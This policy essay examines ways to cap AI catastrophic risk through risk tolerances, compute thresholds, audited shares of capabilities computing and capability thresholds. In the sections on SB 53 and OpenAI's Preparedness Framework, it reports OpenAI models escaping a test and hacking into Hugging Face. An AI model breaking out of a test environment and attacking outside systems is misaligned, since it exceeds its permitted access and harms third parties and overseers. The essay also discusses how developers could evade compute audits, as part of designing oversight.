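Shared uncertainty can do more damage. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the attacker's chance of success at each is 10 percent if the model helping them is weak and 70 percent if it is strong. If nobody knows which it is and the two are equally likely, each stage's assessor can honestly report 40 percent, and an overseer who multiplies the five answers gets 1 percent. The true chance is about 8.4 percent (half of 0.7⁵), because a model that is strong at one stage is strong at all of them. An overseer would make the same mistake by treating two managers'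 bets as independent when both have bought the same bank shares. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, an assumption they consider rarely justified. Modelling the dependencies between inputs is hard work, since ten inputs have 45 pairs.

Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI model can fail in ways that nobody has thought to include in a risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, whose discussion suggested that many current methods may in effect produce only lower bounds on risk, because they cover selected scenarios. An overseer enforcing a cap needs an upper bound. If the included scenarios add up to 0.6 percent a month, the company might be under the cap, or omitted scenarios might add another 2 percent and put it over.

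Where there is no data, modellers ask experts, often through a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, see or discuss the group's answers and then revise their own. Anterola and colleagues note that a panel on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports, while a panel on biological weapons has to rely much more on reasoning about attacks that have never happened. They recommend training experts to judge their own uncertainty better. This should help, but someone who forecasts ordinary events well can still be badly wrong about an unprecedented one.

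Experts' answers can also be hard to turn into a limit. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, participants gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. Catastrophic meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they all described much the same event, it could be as low as 10 percent. The experts were ranking risks to the world, and nobody could work out from their answers how much of the danger to attribute to a particular company.

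Near misses provide some data on the risk of a catastrophe. If one near miss in fifty turned into a catastrophe, a 1 percent monthly risk would correspond to one near miss every two months, which an overseer could count. But nobody can measure that ratio before any catastrophes have happened. A rising count would still be a useful warning if companies kept reporting in the same way. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI near misses are not yet well documented.

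The overseer can also leave a safety margin. If the estimates might be ten times too low, the assessors' figure would have to stay below 0.1 percent to keep the true risk below 1 percent. A margin is sensible if someone knows roughly how large the errors are, but nobody knows this for AI catastrophes. The AI Futures Project already expects 1 percent to be hard to reach, so a tenfold margin might amount to a ban on further development. That could be the right policy, but an overseer who wants a ban should defend it openly.

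Modellers can partly check their models without a catastrophe. They can vary an input to see how much the result changes, compare models built on different assumptions, and test parts of a model against whatever records exist. Jackson and colleagues recommend checks of this kind but accept that a model cannot be shown to be valid if it has never been compared with outcomes. Agreement between models is reassuring only to the extent that they don't share the same flaws.

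### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime is a good place to try all this because attacks are common and there is at least some data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each has four inputs, which combine to give the expected harm per year:

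attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year with a 5 percent chance of success, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raised all four of these numbers by half, the harm would rise about fivefold, to $101 million. An analyst who overestimated each one by 50 percent would overstate the harm by the same factor.

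Murray and colleagues first estimated each input for a world with little or no AI. They then asked how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular problems in two sets of hacking tests. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. The design called for up to 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other scenarios, they simulated experts by prompting copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists.

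With the AI systems available in October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. Murray and colleagues think it fell partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which pulled down the average. The second reason comes from how the simulated experts answered and has nothing to do with crime.

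Humans and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates never differed by more than 15 percent, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. When all the inputs were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. However, one human put an input at a third of its level without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and some were confident in answers that were far from the rest of the group's.

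Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and the spread in the estimates supports that advice. If two reasonable methods gave 0.3 and 3 percent for the same company, whether it met a 1 percent cap would depend entirely on which method the overseer had chosen. AI models have also improved a great deal since October 2025, so the results are more informative about the method than about current danger. The method is more useful for finding out exactly where experts disagree, or which defence would reduce the harm most, because a modeller can rank the defences correctly even if the total is wrong.

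### How much risk developers say they would accept

An outside overseer could start more easily if companies already stated how much risk they were willing to take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 AI companies for such statements and scored each policy against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

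None of the 12 stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability, and all scored below 25 percent on defining a tolerance. Some, like California, specified a level of harm but not the probability of it they would accept. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misaligned AI as exploratory and attached no acceptance criteria to them.

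These scores measure written commitments, so a company with a thin policy may still be careful in practice. Companies have also continued to revise their policies. The scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI, which did the assessment, had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its policy. But anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability by reading it.

Companies have obvious reasons not to state the probability of catastrophe they accept. Writing "We accept a 1 percent chance of killing thousands of people" would bring terrible publicity, and Unilever's trustees showed that a client can use a signed figure in court against the party that signed it. Yet a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down, and if it doesn't, nobody else can object to that level in advance.

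As a modest first step, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator choose a tolerable level of risk, then use a risk model to work out which abilities in an AI system would push the risk above it. Those abilities would trigger safeguards. Until estimates improve, the estimated probability would inform big decisions but not settle them. This seems about right given the current evidence, but such a number constrains a company far less than a loss limit constrains a trustee, because the company can always say that it took the number into account.

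### Added risk and a moving baseline

Some dangers exist without AI. Terrorists have tried to make biological weapons before, for example, and no developer could reasonably be held responsible for all of that risk. For these dangers, Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to limit marginal risk, the increase that an AI system causes. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a danger that only AI creates, such as an AI takeover, there is no existing risk to subtract.

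It is hard to choose the baseline for measuring how much risk a model adds. The baseline could be a world with no AI, or a world that already contains every rival's models. Suppose each new model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already available. After twenty releases, the yearly chance could have risen by 2 percentage points without anyone breaking the limit, because each release can raise the baseline for the next.

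Several companies' policies have taken rivals' models into account when judging risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, the third version of Google DeepMind's policy, unlike the second, allowed the company to justify releasing a model by how little risk it added relative to competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Under such rules, if one company lowers its standards, the others' models look safer by comparison. Koessler and colleagues worry about companies counting future rivals as well, since each company could then be reckless partly because it expected the others to be.

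The companies have a reasonable concern about competition, which supports applying one limit to all of them but doesn't justify letting the limit rise with each release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Holding back a model may also achieve little if an equally dangerous one is free to download.

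SB 53 contains a better baseline, at least for information. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model's output if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. A developer can't rely on this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

Jackson and colleagues expect that, as AI spreads into ordinary work, researchers will struggle to find data on attacks carried out without it. The only way to estimate how much AI adds to that baseline may then be to recruit people and test them with and without its help.

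Such tests are expensive and often small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a 20-person trial that tested whether an early version of the Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a competing model, Kimi K3, did. One participant's result was a significant outlier, and the developer concluded only that neither model gave novices material help. It rightly treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. Even if all 20 novices in a trial fail at a task, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is 14 percent.

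## Limits on computing power

Regulators can count a developer's chips even if they cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe. Developers have to buy or rent chips in huge numbers, which leaves contracts and bills that outsiders can inspect. But this count is only useful if it tracks the danger, and that relationship changes because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model every year.

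### A threshold, a ceiling and a share

California and the European Union both use computing power as a regulatory threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes such thresholds as a way to identify potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny.

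A developer that crosses the computing-power threshold may train a model a hundred times larger if it carries out the duties that crossing triggers. The threshold works like a rule that a poker player must make a phone call once he is $100 down.

An overseer could use either a ceiling on the size of a training run or a cap on the share of computing spent on capabilities (a share cap) as a budget, because both limit computing directly.

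A developer with 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would need about three months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, about 40 percent of its rated speed.

### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and some were well below that amount. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, because the disclosure covered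 only "most" models.

McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. If developers' methods improve by a factor of g each year, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls from C₀ to

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. Nesov guesses that the methods Anthropic gained in 2026 get about three times as much out of the same computing. A model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then need only 10²⁶, which would put it at SB 53's line without making it any less capable.

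Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. If methods improved threefold every year, those gains would offset the tenfold cut in about two years. Legislators who want a FLOP threshold will probably have to keep revising it.

Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold might affect it more than most other developers. It deserves some credit for supporting a rule that may work against its own interests. But outsiders cannot check its figures, and developers usually keep them secret for competitive reasons. That secrecy weakens any FLOP threshold, since often only the developer knows whether a model has crossed it.

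California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model below that line can therefore break into another company without triggering the law. This gap became clear in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ line.

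The definition of a reportable incident may also have mattered. SB 53 defines most such incidents by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a hack that injures nobody can fall outside the law even if the model is large enough to be covered. Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations would cover more models, but state officials still might not hear about the next hack.

After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought the governor had been wrong to veto an earlier, broader bill. That bill also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would not by itself have covered smaller models.

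### Why research computing still matters

McCandlish's figures weaken the case for thresholds and for ceilings on single runs. They are a much weaker argument against limiting a company's total research computing, because the final training run can be a small share of a developer's computing.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It puts the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so OpenAI's share was equivalent to roughly two to three million. At the speed assumed above, two million H100s could complete a training run at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half, or less than half a percent of their computing for the year.

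Much of the rest goes into research. Developers try out new algorithms, generate and filter data, and run AI models that do research themselves, all of which makes the next training run more efficient. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more computing lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel, which speeds up AI research. McCandlish still considers computing an important foundation of that research, but wants regulators to look at models' actual abilities and at how fast AI is accelerating the work.

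A ceiling on training runs doesn't restrict research into better training methods. Developers can therefore build up a stock of methods they haven't yet used in a large run, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". When the regulator eventually approves a larger run, they can use these methods all at once, causing a jump in progress. Thieves could also steal the methods in the meantime. Even if the ceiling never moved, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would let a permitted run achieve after two years what would originally have taken nine times the computing power.

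A share cap slows the research itself. To enforce one, an overseer has to know what all the chips are doing.

### From a log of jobs to a public figure

Dean and Larsen explain how a company could produce that information under VCAD, the system of audited reports on computing that Lifland also recommends. The reports measure computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

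The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, the type of chip and who or what started the job. For a research job, the entry also identifies the code and data used, and any jobs or AI agents that the job launched. For inference (running a finished model to get answers), the entry records which model ran and how much text it processed. The log must also record whether the company later trained on a customer's exchange, because if it did, serving that customer may have contributed to the next model.

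The company next converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes models safer. Dean and Larsen admit that this category is hard to define precisely, but argue that the exact boundary matters little if a company cannot use the exempt category for work that greatly improves its models.

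Chips that are switched off, broken or kept as spares go into a separate idle category. The breakdown below shows Dean and Larsen's illustration of a company before and after it moves computing away from capabilities.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
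| Research that does not improve capabilities, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, the share of computing used for capabilities research falls from 64 percent to 19 percent. Including customer use that feeds into training, the share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Most of the freed computing goes to customers, which would let the company earn money from it.

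The company then publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with the method, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it has classed as not improving capabilities, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it uses.

That sample is a more powerful check than it may appear. If a fraction f of the computing in the exempt category really went to capabilities, the chance that 30 sampled projects include at least one mislabelled one is

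1 − (1 − f)³⁰

This is 45 percent if f is 2 percent, and 96 percent if f is 10 percent. In the "after" column, research that doesn't improve capabilities takes 11 percent of all computing. Hiding another 6 percent of the total there would mean mislabelling more than half of the category, and a sample would almost certainly contain many mislabelled projects.

Readers still have to recognise mislabelled projects from the company's own descriptions. If 10 percent of the category is mislabelled and readers spot only one such project in ten, the chance of catching at least one in a given report drops from 96 to 26 percent. The auditor therefore needs to see the code behind the descriptions.

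Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put the report in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as their financial disclosures. They think this would make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully. An outside auditor would then verify the report.

### What a 15 percent cap would buy

Once such reports exist, a regulator or board could add a limit to them. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use the term for a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems that improve AI.

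A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a developer's computing power also quadruples every year. If it cuts the share for capabilities from 66 to 15 percent, its capabilities work will be back at the old absolute level after

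ln(66/15) / ln 4 = 1.07 years

or about 13 months. A cut to 20 percent would give about 10 months. The developer stays that far behind where it would have been, but its research keeps growing as fast as before. Trustees who cap shares at a percentage of the fund similarly let the sum invested in them grow with the fund.

A company could also raise its allowance by adding chips for other purposes. Under a 15 percent cap, every 85 chips it added for customers would let it add 15 for capabilities research. An absolute cap on research computing would remove this incentive. Its effect on small developers would depend on whether the regulator set the same cap for everyone. It could be harder on a small developer that was catching up, or easier on one that was already small.

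Dean and Larsen do not think a year is enough. They think a cap alone would most likely fail to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the delay to adopt a more durable policy. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

The AI Futures Project, where both proposals originated, also sees a flaw in the timing of a constant share, which gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and more capable models could help with safety research. A limit on which models may do AI research would have more of its effect then. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) still concludes that compute caps are about as good as such a limit or slightly better, and that using both would be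 best if politics allowed.

A share cap is only loosely related to the harm. It limits the pace of research whether a project is reckless or careful, and a chip that runs an AI researcher may contribute more to progress next year than it does today. However, a developer cannot escape a share cap simply by training its models more efficiently, as it could with a FLOP threshold.

### How far off an audited figure could be

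Enforcing a 15 percent cap requires a measurement that can distinguish 15 percent from 20. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak for this, because a binding slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure.

The meaning of a 6 percent error depends on what it is a percentage of:

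| If the 6 percent is a share of | A reported 15 percent could really be | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The reported figure | 15.9% | About one-seventeenth |
| The company's total computing power | 21% | Two-fifths |

An error of 0.9 percentage points would hardly matter, but an error of 6 points would cut the delay in the calculation above from about 13 months to 10. To keep the true share at or below 15 percent, a regulator would then have to cap the reported share at 9 percent. Any rule should state the error in percentage points of total computing.

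Honest mistakes would probably fall on both sides of the true figure. A developer that wants to do more research has a reason to make all its errors in one direction and keep them just small enough to pass. Banks have the same incentive when they report value at risk (VaR).

Anthropic has already published some figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company allocates computing, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the analysis's estimate for safety work, 6 percent of AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. The ratio is almost the same in the "before" column of the table, where exempt research makes up 4 of the 68 research points. In the "after" column it makes up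 11 of 30, or 37 percent.

One week provides little evidence for judging a company, and a developer that chooses which week to report can choose one that makes it look good. A report every two weeks would remove that choice.

Financial records offer a second check. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing put the company's computing bill at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Spending doesn't translate directly into GPU-hours, and research in a company's accounts includes safety work. But if a company told investors that most of its computing went to research and told a regulator that 15 percent did, an auditor would have reason to investigate the discrepancy.

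### Minimum shares instead of a cap

In August 2026, three months before the 15 percent proposal, the AI Futures Project suggested that a regulator set minimum shares of computing power for permitted uses instead of directly capping the share for capabilities. For example, if at least 70 percent had to go to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, only 5 percent would remain for capabilities.

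Everything done with the 25 percent of computing power would have to be public, including the results and most of the code. The main attraction is that auditors would check whether the company had published a project instead of deciding whether it was safety or capabilities research. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

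Even with publication, some safety research would still advance capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that this research gives capabilities the same boost as another 5 percent of computing power, which doubles their effective share to 10 percent. The project would start with a much lower minimum share for safety, around 5 percent, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to be working.

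Requiring publication could also make the research less useful, because researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's newest systems if they then had to publish how those systems work. The proposal allows approved exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture, and lets auditors grant more case by case, but each exception reintroduces some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

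The minimum share of computing power reserved for customers needs its own rules. Otherwise, a developer could have an outside firm generate training data on its models, count this as customer use and then buy the data. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' exchanges with the models. A minimum of 100 percent would amount to a pause, though employees could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

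Less than a third of Anthropic's computing spending went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, far short of seventy percent. A company that could not find enough paying customers to reach that share would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

It is also uncertain whether customers should be protected this much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that can free computing power for safety research by serving customers less or by doing less capabilities research. The regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. In the baseline case, the company takes the computing power from customers and does most of the safety work early. The modeled probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

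Those results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. In this model, an overseer who cares about safety might gain more from a minimum for safety research than from a cap on capabilities. The result assumes computing spent on safety reliably produces knowledge that lowers the risk. If safety research is limited by ideas or time, extra chips will help less and a slower pace will help more.

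### What auditors can check today

An auditor with good access could already check much of this. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. The AI Futures Project thinks that, within one country, auditors with employee-level access would be enough if the government enforced the rules. Auditors might not even be needed if there were heavy penalties, interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

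| What the auditor needs to know | What is possible now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the developer uses | Comparing purchases, rental contracts and electricity bills | A reliable way to find chips obtained through other companies |
| What those chips did | Reading logs, sampling jobs and interviewing staff | Records that the developer cannot alter |
| Whether the work improved capabilities | Reading the code and asking researchers | A tested definition |
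| Whether a rival country is complying | Inspectors and satellites, mainly to confirm a shutdown | Monitoring equipment that both sides trust |

The chips a developer uses are harder to count than the ones it owns. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), some developers mainly use computing rented from cloud companies. But renting could also help an auditor, who can ask the cloud company for the figures, much as a fund's auditor can go directly to its banks.

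However, the auditor would have to know which companies to ask. A developer with the equivalent of two million H100s could increase its computing power by 5 percent by secretly obtaining 100,000 more. That is half a percent of the world's supply, and frontier developers hold less than half of that supply.

Current commercial chips have no tamper-evident way to record their own use, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). Whoever controls the computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. An auditor reading a developer's logs therefore depends on records the developer could have changed. Investors in Structured Alpha were in the same position. But forging logs at a large company would require many employees to cooperate, and any of them might report it. The AI Futures Project recommends developing software that proves which job ran. A company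 could probably defeat such software only by physically tampering with its own data centres.

Whistleblowers are much less help against another government. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the size of a training run or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch a state determined to cheat. Inspectors would need evidence about individual jobs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how to collect it with network taps, which record the traffic between machines. Separate computers would then repeat some of the work to check whether it matched what the operator had declared.

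Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) by the LessWrong writer David (in Somerville), who is not a specialist. Today, a treaty to stop training would probably require countries to shut down data centres, and better tools would let them switch the machines back on. A domestic cap on computing power can start sooner because it needs auditors and legal powers more than new hardware.

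Even an auditor who sees everything may not be able to publish much of it. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted.

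That arrangement might work for a share cap, since the public mainly needs one percentage and the name of someone who will vouch for it. Readers of company accounts also rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices. But financial auditors follow common standards, and no standard method yet exists for counting AI computing.

### Staying within the number

The most obvious way to game a share cap is to misclassify research. Much research improves both safety and capabilities, so a company can truthfully describe a project as safety research and leave out its effect on capabilities. Dean and Larsen's broad definition helps, because a project with both effects counts against the cap. But it could also discourage safety research that makes models more useful, because that research would use up some of the company's allowance.

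A developer might also have some of its research done on another company's chips, through a partner or a supplier. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about outside computing and misclassification because a company can do either without explicitly lying. They want every report to state that the company is doing neither, so that a company concealing either one would have to make a false statement.

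Accounting choices can change the figure even when the research stays the same. Suppose a company has 50,000 old chips and 50,000 new ones, and each new chip does the work of three old ones. If it puts 15,000 of the new chips on capabilities research, it is using 15 percent of its chips but 22.5 percent of its computing power. Publishing the conversion ratios lets outsiders notice the effect of these choices, but a rule that fixed the ratios in advance would be better.

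*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards to address the ambiguities in FLOP and cost thresholds. The principles are meant to make gaming harder, avoid discouraging work that reduces risk, and give consistent results across companies and countries. A common standard would let a regulator compare two developers' reports and would keep each developer from choosing the most convenient method. When the standard changes, companies could follow Norway's rule and keep publishing the old figure for a while.

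Copying from stronger models is harder to deal with. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one and gains much of that model's ability with far less computing. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. A count of the copying developer's FLOP leaves out the computing used to develop the original model.

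When a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, a regulator could add the computing used to train the stronger model to the new model's total. A copy of a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would then exceed SB 53's threshold, however little computing its own training used. But a small firm that trained a model on a few thousand answers from a popular chatbot might also exceed the threshold, and it would have no way of knowing because the chatbot's developer keeps its computing total secret.

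## Limits on measured capability

A model distilled from a stronger one can have a small FLOP count and still write the same malware. A regulator who tests the model itself doesn't need to know how the developer made it. Capability is a better guide to harm than computing power, as Koessler and colleagues argued. But someone has to measure capability, and the developer may want a low result.

### A line that nobody uses up

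Companies already apply a mild version of this idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve safety policies that AI developers had published. Companies with these thresholds promise to add safeguards when tests suggest that a model has reached one, such as better protection against theft or stricter controls on what the model will do for users. Eight of the twelve policies also describe conditions under which the company would halt development.

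Unlike a risk budget, which shrinks as people draw on it, a capability threshold stays the same no matter how many models a company releases. A company can release ten models just below the threshold, and the tenth is held to the same limit as the first. Running a million copies of a model instead of a thousand doesn't change what one copy scores, although a million copies could do far more damage.

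### How the companies word it

Three developers describe roughly the same danger, a model that helps people make weapons capable of mass killing. The wording below comes from the versions METR compared.

| Policy | Whom the model helps | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | It can "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it |
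| OpenAI, version 2 | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | People with low to medium resources | An uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each fix a baseline, so a rival's release can't make their own models look safer under this wording. The policies are much vaguer about how much help counts. Suppose 10 percent of novices complete a dangerous task without the model and 20 percent with it. The model has doubled the success rate but raised it by only ten percentage points, and none of the three policies specifies whether that is enough. Even with 100 novices in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

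Anthropic released a substantially different policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One of its thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. Readers found even this numerical threshold hard to interpret, so Anthropic published a clearer definition in April. Version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in force since July.

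Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Microsoft's policy defends qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science is still developing. METR notes that only xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Flexibility is as useful to a company that has just crossed its own threshold as it is to an honest company that has learned something new.

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply the capability thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* to a real case. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. A model can reach Critical in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High when its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.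 According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that the threshold might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

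OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a newer model. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious way to apply a threshold, and OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing the result. But the post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that the company may resume once it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard", which it has never published. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes the same complaint about the category for AI that improves itself, and adds that this was the only category in which no outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5.

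The European Union's code of practice for AI developers addresses part of the problem. Companies that follow it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### A ceiling on a score

A true cap would forbid a developer from building a model above a given level of capability, or from using such a model for certain purposes. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale.

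The index assumes that a model's ability C, a benchmark's difficulty D and a slope a together predict the share of tasks the model will solve:

share solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty solves half the tasks. Epoch AI estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together from many models' results, so it can compare two models that took different tests if enough other models link those tests. The size of a point is arbitrary, as it is on a temperature scale.

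OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169, according to ptd's LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026). The table shows what models near that score would achieve on two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Index score | Hard benchmark (difficulty 160) | Easy benchmark (difficulty 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 60% | 98.8% |
| 169 | 71% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 80% | 99.6% |

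Five points make a visible difference on the hard benchmark but change the result on the easy one by half a percentage point or less, which a few wrongly marked answers could hide. Benchmarks become less informative in this way as models improve, and some were faulty to begin with. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

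An index can still measure capability after models saturate its older benchmarks if someone keeps adding harder ones. But each addition may slightly change older models' scores, so a law that set a ceiling of 180 would have to specify the version of the index.

Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a measurement error of 5 points equals about four months of progress. In the post, ptd points out that 5 points also used to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take a human.

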